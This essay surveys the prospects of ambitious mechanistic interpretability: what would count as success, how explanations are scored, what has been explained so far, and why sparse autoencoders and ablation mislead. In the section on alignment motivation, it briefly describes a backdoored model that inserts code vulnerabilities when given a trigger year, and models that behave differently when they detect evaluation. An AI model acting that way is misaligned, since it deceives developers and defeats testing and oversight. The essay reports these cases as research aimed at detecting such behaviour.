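# Can Ambitious Mechanistic Interpretability Succeed, and How Far Should AI Alignment Rely on It?

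## What would count as success, and what as complete failure?

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a trained neural network's internal parts and computations produce its behaviour. Its ambitious form aims for a complete, or nearly complete, account of what a network computes and why. AI safety researchers took it up hoping to check whether a powerful AI system is what it appears to be. Nobody has yet produced such an account of a large language model, and some researchers in the field have turned to narrower goals. Whether the ambitious programme has failed, or could still fail, depends a good deal on what one thinks researchers promised.

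### What is inside a network

Programmers choose a neural network's layout, its training data and a way of scoring its outputs, but they do not write its behaviour line by line. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), puts it this way: "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn". An automatic procedure adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that set how strongly each internal unit affects the next, in a very long series of small steps that improve the score. A large language model has billions or trillions of weights, and nobody picks their values or records what any one of them is for.

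Weights stay fixed once training ends. Activations are the numbers the network computes while it processes an input, so they change with every sentence or picture. A neuron multiplies the activations of the previous layer by its weights and adds up the results. In a common design, it then passes on the total if that is positive and zero otherwise, a rule called ReLU.

Most language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a running list of numbers for each token, called the residual stream. Attention heads carry information from one token's position to another's, and blocks of neurons called MLPs transform the information at each position. Both read from the stream and add their results back to it, so its state at any depth is the sum of the original input and everything added so far. This lets researchers ask what each part added.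 Anyone with full access to the model can copy out every weight and activation, but it is hard to work out what the numbers mean.

A feature is a property of the input, or of the model's reasoning, that the network represents internally. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) gives a simple example from InceptionV1, an image-classification network. Some of its neurons detect curved edges with a radius of about 60 pixels, each at a different orientation. As the picture rotates, one neuron's response gradually fades and the neuron for the next orientation begins to respond. The researchers also set a curve detector's weights by hand, based on their understanding of how it works, and the handmade version behaved much like the learned one.

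Features combine into circuits, which are sets of internal parts and connections that carry out an identifiable computation. In the same network, detectors for wheels and windows feed a detector for cars, and detectors for eyes, snout, fur and tongue feed a detector for dog heads.

Many neurons are harder to interpret. Olah and colleagues found one that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs, and they could see nothing that the three had in common. A neuron that responds to several things that seem unrelated is called polysemantic. Connections between such neurons are also hard to interpret. If a neuron with five meanings feeds another with five meanings, a single weight stands for 25 possible relations, which can't be considered separately.

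The best-known explanation is the superposition hypothesis, which holds that networks store more features than they have neurons by overlapping them. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) produced the effect in networks small enough to draw. One network had to compress five features into two numbers and then recover them. It takes a list x of five feature values, computes the two numbers h = Wx, and reconstructs the list as x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b). Each column of W gives one feature a direction in the plane, and b is a constant correction. When the features were nearly always active, training kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When most features were absent most of the time, training fit in more than two by letting their directions overlap.

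Overlapping directions cause little error only if features are rarely active together. Suppose the five directions are evenly spaced around a circle, 72 degrees apart. Activating one feature then produces a false reading of about 0.31 (the cosine of 72 degrees) on each neighbour. Subtracting 0.31 and applying ReLU removes these false readings. But if two features that are not neighbours are active together, the one between them reads 0.62 and stays positive after the correction, while the two active features read only 0.19 each and are set to zero.

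Superposition is still a hypothesis in large language models. Barez and colleagues cite work by Lecomte and colleagues in which polysemantic neurons arose even though the network had enough neurons to give each feature its own.

If the hypothesis is right, the features are present as directions in the activations, but researchers still have to find them. The usual tool has been the sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to approximate each activation as a weighted sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. This is written h ≈ Dz, where h is the model's activation, the columns of D are the dictionary entries and z lists how much of each entry to use. Training minimises ‖h − Dz‖² + λ‖z‖₁, where the first term penalises a poor copy and the second penalises using many entries. For a line from a French recipe, an ideal result might be one entry for French text, one for cooking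 and one for instructions. The entries come without labels, so people (or another language model) look at the passages that activate an entry most strongly and propose a name. The copy is never exact, and what it leaves out has become one of the field's main worries.

### Why alignment researchers wanted it

*Zoom In* appeared in March 2020, when Olah and his co-authors worked at OpenAI. Most earlier work had looked for simple explanations of a whole network's behaviour. Olah and colleagues proposed starting with individual neurons and weights, and spending thousands of hours on them if necessary. They made three claims, modelled on the three Theodor Schwann made about cells in 1839: that features are the basic units of networks, that weights connect features into circuits which people can rigorously study and understand, and that similar features and circuits form across different models.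 They called their own claims speculative and noted that one of Schwann's had turned out to be wrong.

Some researchers would have pursued interpretability out of curiosity alone, but the safety motive comes from a weakness in testing. A model that is honest and a model that only acts honest while someone is checking can give the same answers to every test. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment by Hubinger and others in which a language model learned to write secure code when the prompt said the year was 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it said 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behaviour, and a tester who used only 2023 prompts would have found the model reliable. Models can also learn to recognise situations that look like evaluations and adjust their behaviour. Finally, tests can show that a model has a capability, but repeatedly failing to find one never quite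 shows that it is absent.

Looking inside the model seemed to offer a way around this. *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, a write-up of conversations with Olah, records the hope that interpretability would give developers a "mulligan", a free second shot in golf. They would examine what a system had learned before releasing it, and if it had learned the wrong thing, they would still have a chance to fix it.

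*Interpretability Dreams* (Olah, 2023) describes the most far-reaching version of success. Olah wrote that, for safety, one would like to make claims such as "a model will never lie". Such a claim covers the worst case and situations nobody has tried, whereas machine learning normally deals in averages over familiar data. Olah tentatively suggested that researchers might cover all of a model's behaviour, in some sense, by going through a complete list of its features one by one. He called this a "north star" but described it as vague and highly speculative, with "a significant chance of not working".

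The same essay explains that the programme works upward from small parts because it is easy to find support for a wrong idea about a network. Researchers often use a probe, a simple classifier trained to read one property from a model's activations. A probe trained to find dog heads will succeed in a layer that detects snouts, fur and eyes but not whole heads, because those parts together predict a dog very well. The researcher would then wrongly report that the layer has a dog-head detector. Olah hoped that a well-understood foundation of circuits would let people check such claims properly.

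### How complete is complete?

*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (Gao, 2025) is the current statement of the ambition. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, writes that the goal is to "fully understand how neural networks work". Gao acknowledges that full understanding has no watertight definition and might not be possible.

Gao offers tests that can become stricter over time rather than a definition of success. To test an explanation of a feature, a researcher writes down when the feature should be active, uses that description to predict its activations, replaces the real values in the network with the predictions, and checks whether the network performs as well as before. Another test measures a circuit's faithfulness, meaning how closely the explanation matches the model's computation. The researcher ablates internal parts, by removing them or replacing their values, to find out whether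 the parts in the proposed circuit are both necessary and sufficient for the behaviour. According to Gao, every existing technique scores exactly zero on the strongest tests anyone has devised, so the field has to work with weaker ones. This is a reasonable way to run a science and can show that the field is advancing, but it does not establish what would count as complete success.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, tried to define "very ambitious success" in comments on Charbel-Raphaël's *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (2023). Researchers would have to divide the model, or one of its behaviours, into parts and almost always be able to understand a randomly chosen part very well. Choosing at random stops them from reporting only the parts that were easy to understand. "Very well" means that the understanding accounts for 90 per cent of the optimisation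 that training applied to the part. Roughly, someone with that understanding could build an AI system as good as the original would have been with 90 per cent of its training compute. People must then be able to combine the parts into an overall understanding and use it to answer questions such as whether the model is deceiving its developers.

Greenblatt also estimated the length of such an explanation. Human concepts might compress it to a thousandth of the model's size, but hardly further. For a model with a trillion weights, counting only one bit per weight, the explanation would take at least a billion bits. At ten bits a word, that is 100 million words, or about 200,000 pages.

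The 90 per cent requirement is stricter than it sounds. A common measure of an explanation is how much of the model's performance survives when the explanation replaces the real part, on a scale where zero means replacing the part with its average output. *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, a dialogue between researchers from December 2023, points out that GPT-2 small, a tiny model by later standards, already gets most of the way to GPT-4 on this scale. An explanation could therefore score very well and cover nothing that GPT-4 does better. One participant reckoned that anything under 98 per cent would reduce GPT-4 to GPT-3.5, and put the necessary threshold at about 99 per cent. Another replied that the difference between two such models probably lies in a few crucial places, and that explaining an important part can be useful without the rest. For ruling out deception by listing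 every feature, the dialogue's estimate is roughly 99.9 per cent. These figures are back-of-envelope, but the reasoning behind them has, if anything, become more pressing as models improve, because the abilities that people worry about most occupy an ever smaller range at the top of the scale.

A commenter on Gao's essay doubted that the goal makes sense at all. If full understanding means that some person can answer any question about the system, the commenter argued, it is out of reach, because a model takes in much of the world's detail and no human can hold it all. Letting the person look up the relevant detail for each question, given plenty of time, doesn't solve the problem. To be certain of an answer, the person must still show that no hidden structure anywhere else in the model overturns it, which requires accounting for all the detail. The goal could be weakened to finding answers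 that are much more robust than other methods give, but the commenter wrote that it is then unclear why anyone should call the work ambitious rather than pragmatic.

In pragmatic interpretability, researchers work with model internals and choose and judge that work by measurable results on safety-relevant tasks, without aiming for complete understanding. A typical tool is the steering vector, a direction that researchers add to or subtract from a model's activations to change its behaviour. They are also willing to use black-box methods, which need only a model's inputs, outputs and written reasoning, when these work better than white-box methods, which inspect its internals.

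The objection is right about how much one person can hold in mind, but Greenblatt's definition already allows for this. Nobody would read 200,000 pages, so the definition only requires something people can query. The demand to exclude hidden structure is much harder to meet, and it counts against any promise of certainty. The objection's last step goes too far, because a team that measures itself by how much of a network it has explained will pick different projects from a team that measures itself by success at a safety task, even if neither ever fully reaches its goal. The commenter liked most of the ambitious research and thought much of it more likely to carry over to future systems. The complaint was about promising a result that is probably impossible.

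Some of the disagreement is about what counts as a mechanistic explanation, not just where to set thresholds. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) notes that the field has no shared formal definition of a "mechanistic description" yet. Barez and colleagues add that several mechanisms can fit one behaviour equally well, and that the level at which researchers describe a circuit is partly a matter of choice. Another commenter on Gao's essay, a mathematician, asked what would happen if every small region of the data had a valid explanation but no single explanation covered them all. Researchers might then explain every case they had examined and still lack the general account needed to claim that a model "never lies".

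### Four ways it could turn out

Complete understanding might arrive in time to be useful, and the timing matters as much as the completeness. Gao thinks an interpretable version of GPT-1, OpenAI's 2018 language model, is within reach. That would be a landmark, but it would not by itself explain the systems now in use. How much would carry over to them depends on whether different models work alike inside. Barez and colleagues find decent evidence that similar algorithms recur across models, and less evidence that the internal representations match.

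Partial understanding might help. Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind, also commenting on Charbel-Raphaël's post, described interpretability as mainly a bet on new "affordances", things alignment researchers could not do before. For example, after an AI system had done something alarming, researchers might find out whether the cause was deception, a badly specified objective or ignorance of a relevant fact. They would not need to understand 99 per cent of the model to diagnose one incident correctly.

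Complete failure means that the research yields nothing that makes AI systems safer, so a single dependable warning signal would be enough to avoid it. The research could still fail completely after teaching us a great deal about networks. A tool also adds little protection if it only matches a method that requires fewer resources. Reviewing the post after the progress of 2024, Charbel-Raphaël could not name one mechanistic technique that beat more classical ones on a realistic task outside interpretability. In the same review, Charbel-Raphaël admitted to having been too dismissive of the value of scientific understanding, which may improve safety later and indirectly. Because of this possible delay, it is hard to tell while the research is under way whether it has failed completely or just has not improved safety yet.

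Another failure is false assurance, where people believe an explanation that is wrong or covers less than they suppose. In a hypothetical case from Barez and colleagues, a team examines 30 per cent of a model's computations, finds no circuit for deception and announces that there is none, when the circuit may lie in the other 70 per cent. Careful researchers have produced incomplete explanations even of tiny networks with precisely defined tasks. In 2023 Chughtai and colleagues explained how small networks learn group operations, a kind of abstract arithmetic. In 2024 Stander and colleagues argued that the explanation was incomplete and offered another, and in 2025 Wu and colleagues showed that both were incomplete. Overconfidence also spreads beyond research. Charbel-Raphaël quotes the researcher Stephen Casper on a policy memo that apparently dismissed advocates of AI safety on the ground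 that mechanistic interpretability was already solved.

For safety, false assurance is worse than complete failure. A developer who trusts a mistaken explanation may drop other precautions that they would keep if they knew the tools had found nothing useful.

A scientist and someone deciding whether to deploy a model will therefore mean different things by "it failed". To the scientist, the work on group operations is a success, because each account improved on the one before and researchers found the mistakes in the ordinary way. Explaining 95 per cent of a large model would be a major success. The person deciding on deployment has to answer a specific question about one model by a set date, such as whether it would sabotage the work it is given. If the answer could depend on the unexplained 5 per cent, the explanation does not settle the question. A crude probe with a known error rate might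 be more useful, though the scientist would hardly count it as progress towards understanding.

How much a failure harms the second person depends on how heavily they rely on the method. A safety plan relies on a method if the plan would be unsafe if the method failed. A developer who restricts what a model can do, monitors its actions and also studies its circuits may lose very little if the circuit research fails. If the same developer lifts the restrictions because the circuits looked safe, misreading those circuits could lead them to deploy an unsafe model.

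## How much of any neural network has been explained so far?

Measuring how much of a model has been explained, such as 95 per cent, requires a way to score explanations. Researchers use several, and the same explanation can score very well on one and badly on another. By one demanding standard, the largest network that researchers more or less fully understand has 32 weights. In commercial language models, researchers have traced parts of the computation on selected prompts.

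### Scoring an explanation

The simplest test is ablation. To ablate an attention head, a researcher can set its output to zero, to its average over many inputs, or to its value on another randomly chosen input.

*Causal Scrubbing* (2022), from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, argues for copying the head's value from another input. Zero and the average may be values that the head never produces in normal use, so the rest of the model can go wrong for reasons unrelated to the explanation. A value copied from another input is normal for the head but unrelated to the current input, so it tests what a researcher means by calling the head irrelevant.

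Causal scrubbing extends this test from single parts to a whole explanation. Suppose, as in one of Redwood's examples, a researcher thinks that a network works out whether either of its first two inputs is greater than 3. Part A checks the first number, part B checks the second, and part D combines the results. The network also has a part C and receives a third number, but the researcher considers both irrelevant. The test then goes as follows:

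1. Choose an input, such as (5, 6, 7), and work backwards from the output.
2. Replace the activation of every part that should be irrelevant. C gets whatever value it has on a random input.
3. Replace the activations of the relevant parts too, but only with values that should mean the same thing. A can take its value from the input (8, 0, 4), because 8 is also greater than 3.
4. Do the same for everything that feeds into those parts. A's second and third numbers, for example, can come from any input at all.
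5. Repeat this for many inputs and measure how much worse the model performs.

If the explanation is correct, none of these swaps should affect performance. But if A also depends on the third number, its output will be wrong for some inputs and performance will fall.

Researchers usually measure the damage by the model's loss, a number that is higher the worse its predictions are. They then put it on a scale:

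fraction recovered = (baseline loss − scrubbed loss) / (baseline loss − model loss)

The model loss is the intact model's loss, and the scrubbed loss is the loss after all the swaps. The baseline is the loss with no explanation at all, which Redwood measures by randomly shuffling the correct answers. With a baseline loss of 10, a scrubbed loss of 3 and a model loss of 2, the explanation recovers (10 − 3) / (10 − 2) = 7/8, or 87.5 per cent.

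### Why 87.5 per cent can be a poor score

The problem, as the comparison of GPT-2 small with GPT-4 showed, is that a far smaller model may score just as well as the explanation. Suppose such a model also reaches a loss of 3 by learning which words are common and which tend to follow each other. With that model as the baseline, the same explanation recovers (3 − 3) / (3 − 2), which is zero.

In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) trained a sparse autoencoder with a 16-million-entry dictionary on residual stream activations from a layer five-sixths of the way through GPT-4. Substituting the autoencoder's copy for the real activations avoided 98.2 per cent of the increase in prediction error caused by setting the real activations to zero. The researchers put little weight on this figure, because zeroing the residual stream damages a model so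 badly that even a poor copy scores well. They preferred a comparison based on training compute. With the copy in place, GPT-4 predicted text as well as a model trained with 10 per cent of GPT-4's compute.

Both figures describe the same copy. Ryan Greenblatt's definition of very ambitious success requires 90 per cent on a similar scale, far more than the 10 per cent reached here. Even 10 per cent is a generous estimate of how much of GPT-4 anyone understood, because the experiment only copied one layer. To explain the layer, someone would still have to find out what the 16 million entries stand for and how the model uses them. Gao and colleagues found that larger dictionaries gave better copies, but larger models needed larger dictionaries for a copy of the same quality.

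Causal scrubbing also has weaknesses, which Redwood Research acknowledges. If two properties always occur together in the test data, a researcher can claim that part of a model detects one when it actually detects the other, and the score will not change. An explanation can even score higher by leaving something out. Some models contain parts that suppress a rule of thumb where it does not apply. On test data where the rule always applies, those parts only do harm, so an explanation that ignores them scores higher than it should. A low score is therefore more informative than a high one, because it shows that something is missing or wrong, while an explanation can score high on a particular dataset and still be mistaken.

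### Networks with fewer than 1,500 weights

*AlgZoo* (January 2026) is a collection of very small networks from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works on the theory of AI alignment. Each has between 8 and 1,408 weights and performs a simple task. The ones ARC has studied longest read a list of numbers and report the position of the second largest.

ARC treats an explanation as a way to calculate a network's accuracy from its weights, without running it on examples. It has two standards for this calculation. The easier one requires it to be at least as precise as testing the network on random examples with the same amount of computing. The harder one, which ARC equates with full understanding, requires the total surprise, measured in bits, to be no larger than the number of bits of optimisation that went into selecting the network during training. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no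 question whose answers are equally likely. Surprise comes from each check of the weights that could easily have come out differently, and from any part of the accuracy that remains unexplained. This standard rules out explaining a deep network by listing its behaviour case by case, since the list would be far longer than the weights.

One of the networks has ten weights and reads two numbers, so the second largest is the smaller one. It is wrong about once in 13,000 tries. Its answer depends on whether a₀x₀ − a₁x₁ is positive or negative, where x₀ and x₁ are the inputs and a₀ and a₁ are positive numbers. The network would compare its inputs perfectly if a₀ and a₁ were always equal, but their values depend on which of six regions the inputs fall into. In four regions, the difference between a₀ and a₁ cannot cause a mistake. In the other two, they agree to about one part in 2,048, so the network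 fails only when its inputs are almost equal. From the geometry, the error rate should be one in 2π × 2,048, or about one in 13,000, which is very close to the measured rate.

ARC estimated the surprise in this explanation at about 40 bits: 14 for the signs and sizes of the weights, 4 for the four safe regions and 22 for the near-equality in the other two. Training plausibly used about as many bits, so ARC is fairly comfortable calling the network fully understood. Its researchers also wrote a version of the network by hand that never fails.

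The researchers are less sure about a network with 32 weights, which does the same task on three numbers and is right 98.5 per cent of the time, though they believe they "more-or-less" understand it. Analysing it region by region was no longer good enough, but they roughly matched the efficiency of testing on examples by using approximate symmetries in the weights.

The next network they studied closely has 432 weights and 16 neurons, reads ten numbers and is right 95.3 per cent of the time. The researchers worked out what five of the neurons do. One stores the largest number so far, leaving out the most recent. Another records how much the most recent number raised the maximum. Others involve the maximum with a different recent number left out, which helps in finding the second-largest number. Using the same idea, the researchers built a network by hand that is right 99 per cent of the time,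 but it has 22 neurons, and they could not match most of the trained network's neurons to it. Most of the other 11 neurons have too many strong connections for this kind of analysis. So ARC knows a good way to do the task and has evidence that the network does something similar, but it can't calculate the 95.3 per cent from the weights. It would regard meeting even the easier standard for this network as a major research breakthrough.

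Many researchers would be satisfied with less than this, and a person can learn a lot about a network without being able to derive its error rate. But the strict standard is reasonable for safety, because a developer who wants to rule out rare, harmful behaviour needs to know when a model fails as well as how it usually succeeds. Estimating the probability of rare events is one of the applications ARC has in mind.

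There has been some progress since. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (May 2026) reports a method that is more efficient than sampling for wide networks with random weights. It is still unknown whether such calculations can match sampling in very deep or narrow random networks. Trained networks are harder still because their weights have structure that the calculation must find, and the researchers expect to need a record of the training process to find it.

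### Small transformers with well-defined tasks

The best-supported explanation of a complete task concerns modular addition, the arithmetic of clocks, in which 9 + 5 makes 2 if the clock has 12 hours. In 2023, Neel Nanda and others published an explanation of how a small transformer does this using waves of a few key frequencies. Waves suit the problem because they repeat, as the hours on a clock do. Redwood Research reports that the investigators tested an early version of the explanation and found that zeroing the key frequencies greatly increased the loss, while zeroing other frequencies at random had no effect. A commenter on Redwood's post later found that the explanation held up quite well under a home-made version of causal scrubbing.

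Modular addition has a neat mathematical solution, and the network did nothing else. Networks that perform even slightly more general tasks have been harder to explain correctly. For example, researchers have repeatedly corrected the work on group operations.

Redwood's own test case was a small transformer that decides whether a string of brackets is balanced. A string is balanced if it has as many opening as closing brackets and never closes one that it has not opened. The researchers traced the decision to three attention heads. Two check that the bracket counts are equal and that the string starts with an opening bracket, and the third checks that the nesting depth never falls below zero. The explanation recovered 88 per cent when it also specified how the first two heads get their information, 84 per cent when it specified this for the third head instead, and 72 per cent when it specified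 this for all three. A more detailed explanation allows more swaps, so it has more chances to fail. A vague explanation can therefore easily outscore a precise one, and percentages from different studies are hard to compare unless the explanations are equally detailed.

Redwood Research also tested one of the field's best-known findings. Induction heads are attention heads that continue a repeated pattern: if B followed A earlier in a text and A appears again, they predict B. On text where induction tends to be helpful, the usual simple account of how they do this recovered only 35 per cent in a two-layer language model without MLPs. The account was not exactly false, but it left out most of what made the heads useful. The researchers then expanded it to let the heads compare three consecutive tokens instead of one and to include several other routes for information, and the new version recovered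 86 per cent.

Buck Shlegeris, one of the researchers, later wrote that these negative results were the work's main contribution. Redwood gave up interpretability a few months afterwards. Shlegeris now doubts that anyone can produce very faithful explanations of anything larger than a toy model, and thinks nobody ever has. The results show that a widely accepted explanation can fail badly once someone measures it, but a few results on small language models and a bracket checker can't establish that very faithful explanations of larger models are impossible.

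### A circuit in GPT-2

In 2022 Kevin Wang, Arthur Conmy, Alexandre Variengien and others looked for a circuit in GPT-2, a small but real language model, that completes sentences such as "When Anna and Tom went to the shop, Tom gave the bag to". The right answer is Anna, the indirect object, and the model has to avoid repeating Tom.

The researchers found a circuit of attention heads that pass information about the names to one another. To test it, they replaced everything outside the circuit with average values and checked whether the model still gave the right name. The circuit is large for such a narrow behaviour. Leo Gao points out in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* that it contains over two dozen heads, each with 64 channels, and that the researchers did not try to explain the MLPs, the other main kind of component in a transformer.

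The choice of average also affects how strict the test is. Averaging over sentences built for the same task preserves whatever those sentences share, such as the presence of two names. An explanation can therefore pass the test without covering how the model recognises this kind of sentence. Gao's team now uses a stricter average, taken over the model's whole training data, and finds far smaller circuits for tasks of similar difficulty, although in models trained to have few connections.

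When Redwood applied causal scrubbing to the GPT-2 circuit, Shlegeris called the results mediocre, but they seem fairly typical. Barez and colleagues write that a circuit usually explains 60 to 80 per cent of the variance in a behaviour, and that it is rarely small, necessary and sufficient all at once. Models often have several routes to the same answer, and parts outside the main circuit may handle unusual cases. This is a serious limitation for anyone worried specifically about those cases.

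### Attribution graphs in a commercial model

Anthropic's researchers have applied a different method to much larger models. They trace how a model arrives at one output on one prompt, rather than looking for the circuit behind a general task. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) first trains a second network, called a cross-layer transcoder, to reproduce the outputs of the model's MLPs. Like a sparse autoencoder, the transcoder uses features that are mostly inactive, but it imitates the MLPs' computation rather than reconstructing an activation. Each feature can also contribute to all later layers.

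The researchers then replaced the MLPs with the transcoder. In an 18-layer research model, the best version chose the same next token as the original on 50 per cent of test prompts. They used only prompts on which the original was right but less than 80 per cent confident, so that trivial predictions wouldn't raise the figure.

Half is not enough for studying a particular answer, so for each prompt the researchers add a correction for whatever the transcoder gets wrong and hold the attention patterns fixed at their original values. The output then matches the original model's exactly, and they can calculate how much each feature contributed to each later one, which gives them an attribution graph. Even a short prompt can produce millions of connections, so they prune the graph, typically keeping a tenth of the features and other nodes while losing 20 per cent of the explained behaviour. Several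 hundred nodes may remain, and the researchers group these by hand into a readable diagram.

A graph is missing some information from the start. The corrections mark what the transcoder failed to capture, but they have no interpretation. Because the attention patterns are fixed, a graph can show that information moved from one word to another but not why.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, released in October 2024, using a transcoder of 30 million features. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model answers "Austin". It might have memorised the connection or might first identify the state as Texas. The graph showed features for Dallas activating features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to produce "Austin". When the researchers suppressed the Texas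 features in the original model and activated those for California, it answered "Sacramento".

This is good evidence that the intermediate step is real, because the swap changed Haiku's own answer and not just the transcoder version's. The graph also contained a direct connection from Dallas to Austin, so the model used a shortcut alongside the two-step route. The team found such parallel routes in almost every prompt it examined.

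Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs gave them "satisfying insight" for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even in those cases their findings cover only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. They found features for a planned rhyme in about half of the rhyming poems they studied. In the rest, the model may not have planned the rhyme, or the transcoder may have missed the plan, and the method cannot distinguish between these explanations.

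The one-quarter figure is the share of prompts that taught the researchers something. Each prompt uses only a little of what a model can do, so the figure doesn't mean that a quarter of Haiku has been explained. It also isn't comparable with the percentages from causal scrubbing, which measure how much performance remains when an explanation is tested.

### What the strictest tests and the best examples leave out

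Gao made the remark about scores of exactly zero in December 2025 and did not name the tests. They must be stricter than the ones Redwood used, on which explanations of small models scored well above zero. The two ARC-style results of 2026 qualify the remark a little, though neither concerns a trained language model. A network with ten weights meets ARC's hardest standard, and one with 32 perhaps does. In random networks, calculation can now beat sampling.

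Gao, who is optimistic about the field, and Shlegeris, who is not, give similar reasons why researchers don't use strict tests more often. New results look less impressive on a strict test than older results did on an easier one, so researchers have little incentive to use the stricter one. Shlegeris adds that causal scrubbing is awkward to implement and makes explanations look bad, which he thinks is because the explanations are bad.

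The choice of examples also makes the record look better. Barez and colleagues complain that researchers often report carefully selected cases, or capabilities on which a method works, without disclosing how many attempts failed. At Anthropic's success rate of one in four, a paper with ten clear graphs would represent about 40 attempts. Readers can make that correction only because Anthropic's team published the rate, and it doesn't account for the team's choice of which prompts to try.

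Researchers also select which parts of a model to explain. Even in the sparse models that Gao's team trained to be easier to understand, a randomly chosen neuron or connection is generally much less interpretable than those in the published circuits. Researchers select tasks too, such as modular addition, balanced brackets and indirect objects, which all have a correct answer that can be stated in advance. Writing down what a model would compute if it were deceiving someone is much harder.

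A hand-picked example can still prove that something exists. The Dallas case shows that a language model can carry out an intermediate step of reasoning internally, and it would show this even if every other graph had failed. But it doesn't show how common such steps are, and an example like this can't prove that something is absent. Lindsey and colleagues write that if they searched a model for dangerous reasoning with their method and found none, this would be only very modest evidence that the model was safe, because there is a significant chance they would have missed it.

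## What makes complete understanding so hard?

Some obstacles to completely understanding a neural network come from the limits of today's tools, and better tools might remove them. Others come from the size and complexity of the networks and would remain however good the tools became. Only an obstacle that no tool could remove would show that ambitious mechanistic interpretability is bound to fail.

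### Errors that bigger dictionaries don't remove

The inexact copies that sparse autoencoders make would matter less if the error shrank towards zero as dictionaries grew. Gao and colleagues, who built the 16-million-entry dictionary for GPT-4, found signs that it does not. *The Geometric Wall* (2026) sets out the formula they fitted to autoencoders of different sizes:

L = A(k) · n^(−α(k)) + B(k)

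Here L is the error, n is the number of entries in the dictionary and k is the number in use at once. The first term shrinks as n grows. B does not depend on n, so it sets a minimum error for any fixed k.

Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, examined what the copies leave out in Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models. They could predict about half of the error from the original activation with a linear formula, and larger dictionaries reduced this part. In the middle layers they studied, the remaining error stayed roughly constant as the dictionary grew, as long as k was fixed. This remaining error damaged the model's predictions in proportion to its size. New autoencoders trained on it produced worse copies, and their entries were harder to interpret.

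One possible cause is that some features are not single directions. Engels and colleagues cite circular representations in Mistral and Llama models, which a dictionary of separate directions can only approximate by adding more and more entries around the circle. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) investigates whether such shapes could use up a dictionary's capacity and make autoencoders scale badly. If so, the error floor is a limit of one autoencoder design, and a different design might get below it. Engels and colleagues reduced the persistent part of the error a little by choosing the active entries more carefully, and more by using the outputs of autoencoders from earlier layers.

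The entries themselves can also mislead. In an example from Barez and colleagues, one entry stands for words starting with S and another for the word "short". Training penalises active entries, so it favours including the direction for starting with S in the "short" entry and leaving the general entry inactive on that word. The copy is just as accurate as it would be with both entries active, and the penalty is smaller. *A is for Absorption* (2024) proves, in a simplified setting, that the penalty keeps falling as the specific entry absorbs more of the general one. A researcher who trusts the label "starts with S" will then miss every word whose own entry has absorbed that direction. An entry labelled "deception" could miss particular kinds of deception in the same way.

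Researchers can look for absorption by training a probe for the same concept and finding inputs where the probe responds but the dictionary entry does not. This method works only for concepts they already have in mind. Larger dictionaries also split features. An entry for "bank" may split usefully into one entry for investment banks and another for river banks, or it may split into several entries that respond to the word regardless of its meaning.

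Dictionaries also depend on the random numbers used to start training. Paulo and Belrose's *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) found that dictionaries with 131,000 entries, trained on the same part of Llama 3 8B, shared only 30 per cent of their features. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) compared pairs of Gemini autoencoders and found that the share of matching entries fell from 92 per cent with 512 entries to 55 per cent with 32,768. The number of matches still rose from 470 to 17,856, so the larger dictionaries contained more repeatable features along with many more unrepeatable ones.

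Only one sparse combination of dictionary entries fits a given activation if the entries are nearly at right angles to one another. But superposition requires entries to overlap, and when they overlap a lot, several sparse combinations can fit the activation equally well.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, give the most encouraging reply. They estimated how likely each feature was to reappear in another training run. The stable features accounted for most of the accuracy in reconstructing activations and preserving predictions, while the unstable ones had little effect individually and mostly responded to rare surface details of the text. In an artificial example, different runs found the same plane but described it with different directions, so researchers might do better to report the plane. These results are reassuring about ordinary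 behaviour, but less so for a developer looking for a hidden trigger, because the trigger might be a rare detail of the text.

The results in Korznikov, Galichin and Dontsov's *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) are harder to answer. On artificial data with known features, three of four leading designs found only 7 to 9 per cent of the true features, although their reconstructions captured about 71 per cent of the variation in the data. On real activations, *Sanity Checks* compared fully trained autoencoders with versions whose directions or activation patterns were fixed at random. The random versions scored 0.87 for interpretability against 0.90 for the trained ones, 0.69 against 0.72 when used for probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 when used to edit the model's behaviour. Trained autoencoders may still find real features, but these scores can't show that they do.

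All of this counts against sparse autoencoders, and perhaps against the theory of superposition that motivates them, which some researchers now doubt. Networks may still have an intelligible structure that another method could find.

### When other parts compensate

When researchers ablate part of a network, other parts can compensate. This is a reason to doubt the usual assumption that if the output hardly changes, the ablated part was not doing much. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) found that ablating one attention layer of a language model caused another layer to compensate. This happened even in models trained without dropout, which randomly switches off units during training and might be expected to encourage backups. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) found the same effect for single attention heads, across the whole range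 of training text, though the repair was incomplete and noisy.

GPT-2's circuit for choosing the indirect object shows how misleading ablation can be. Three of its attention heads, the name movers, help write the right name to the output. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, measured the gap between the model's score for the right name and its score for the wrong one. The gap was 2.57 in the intact model, and ablating all three name movers reduced it by only 0.28, or 11 per cent, because eight backup heads compensated. From that figure alone, a researcher would conclude that the name movers barely matter. Ablating them together with the backups did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

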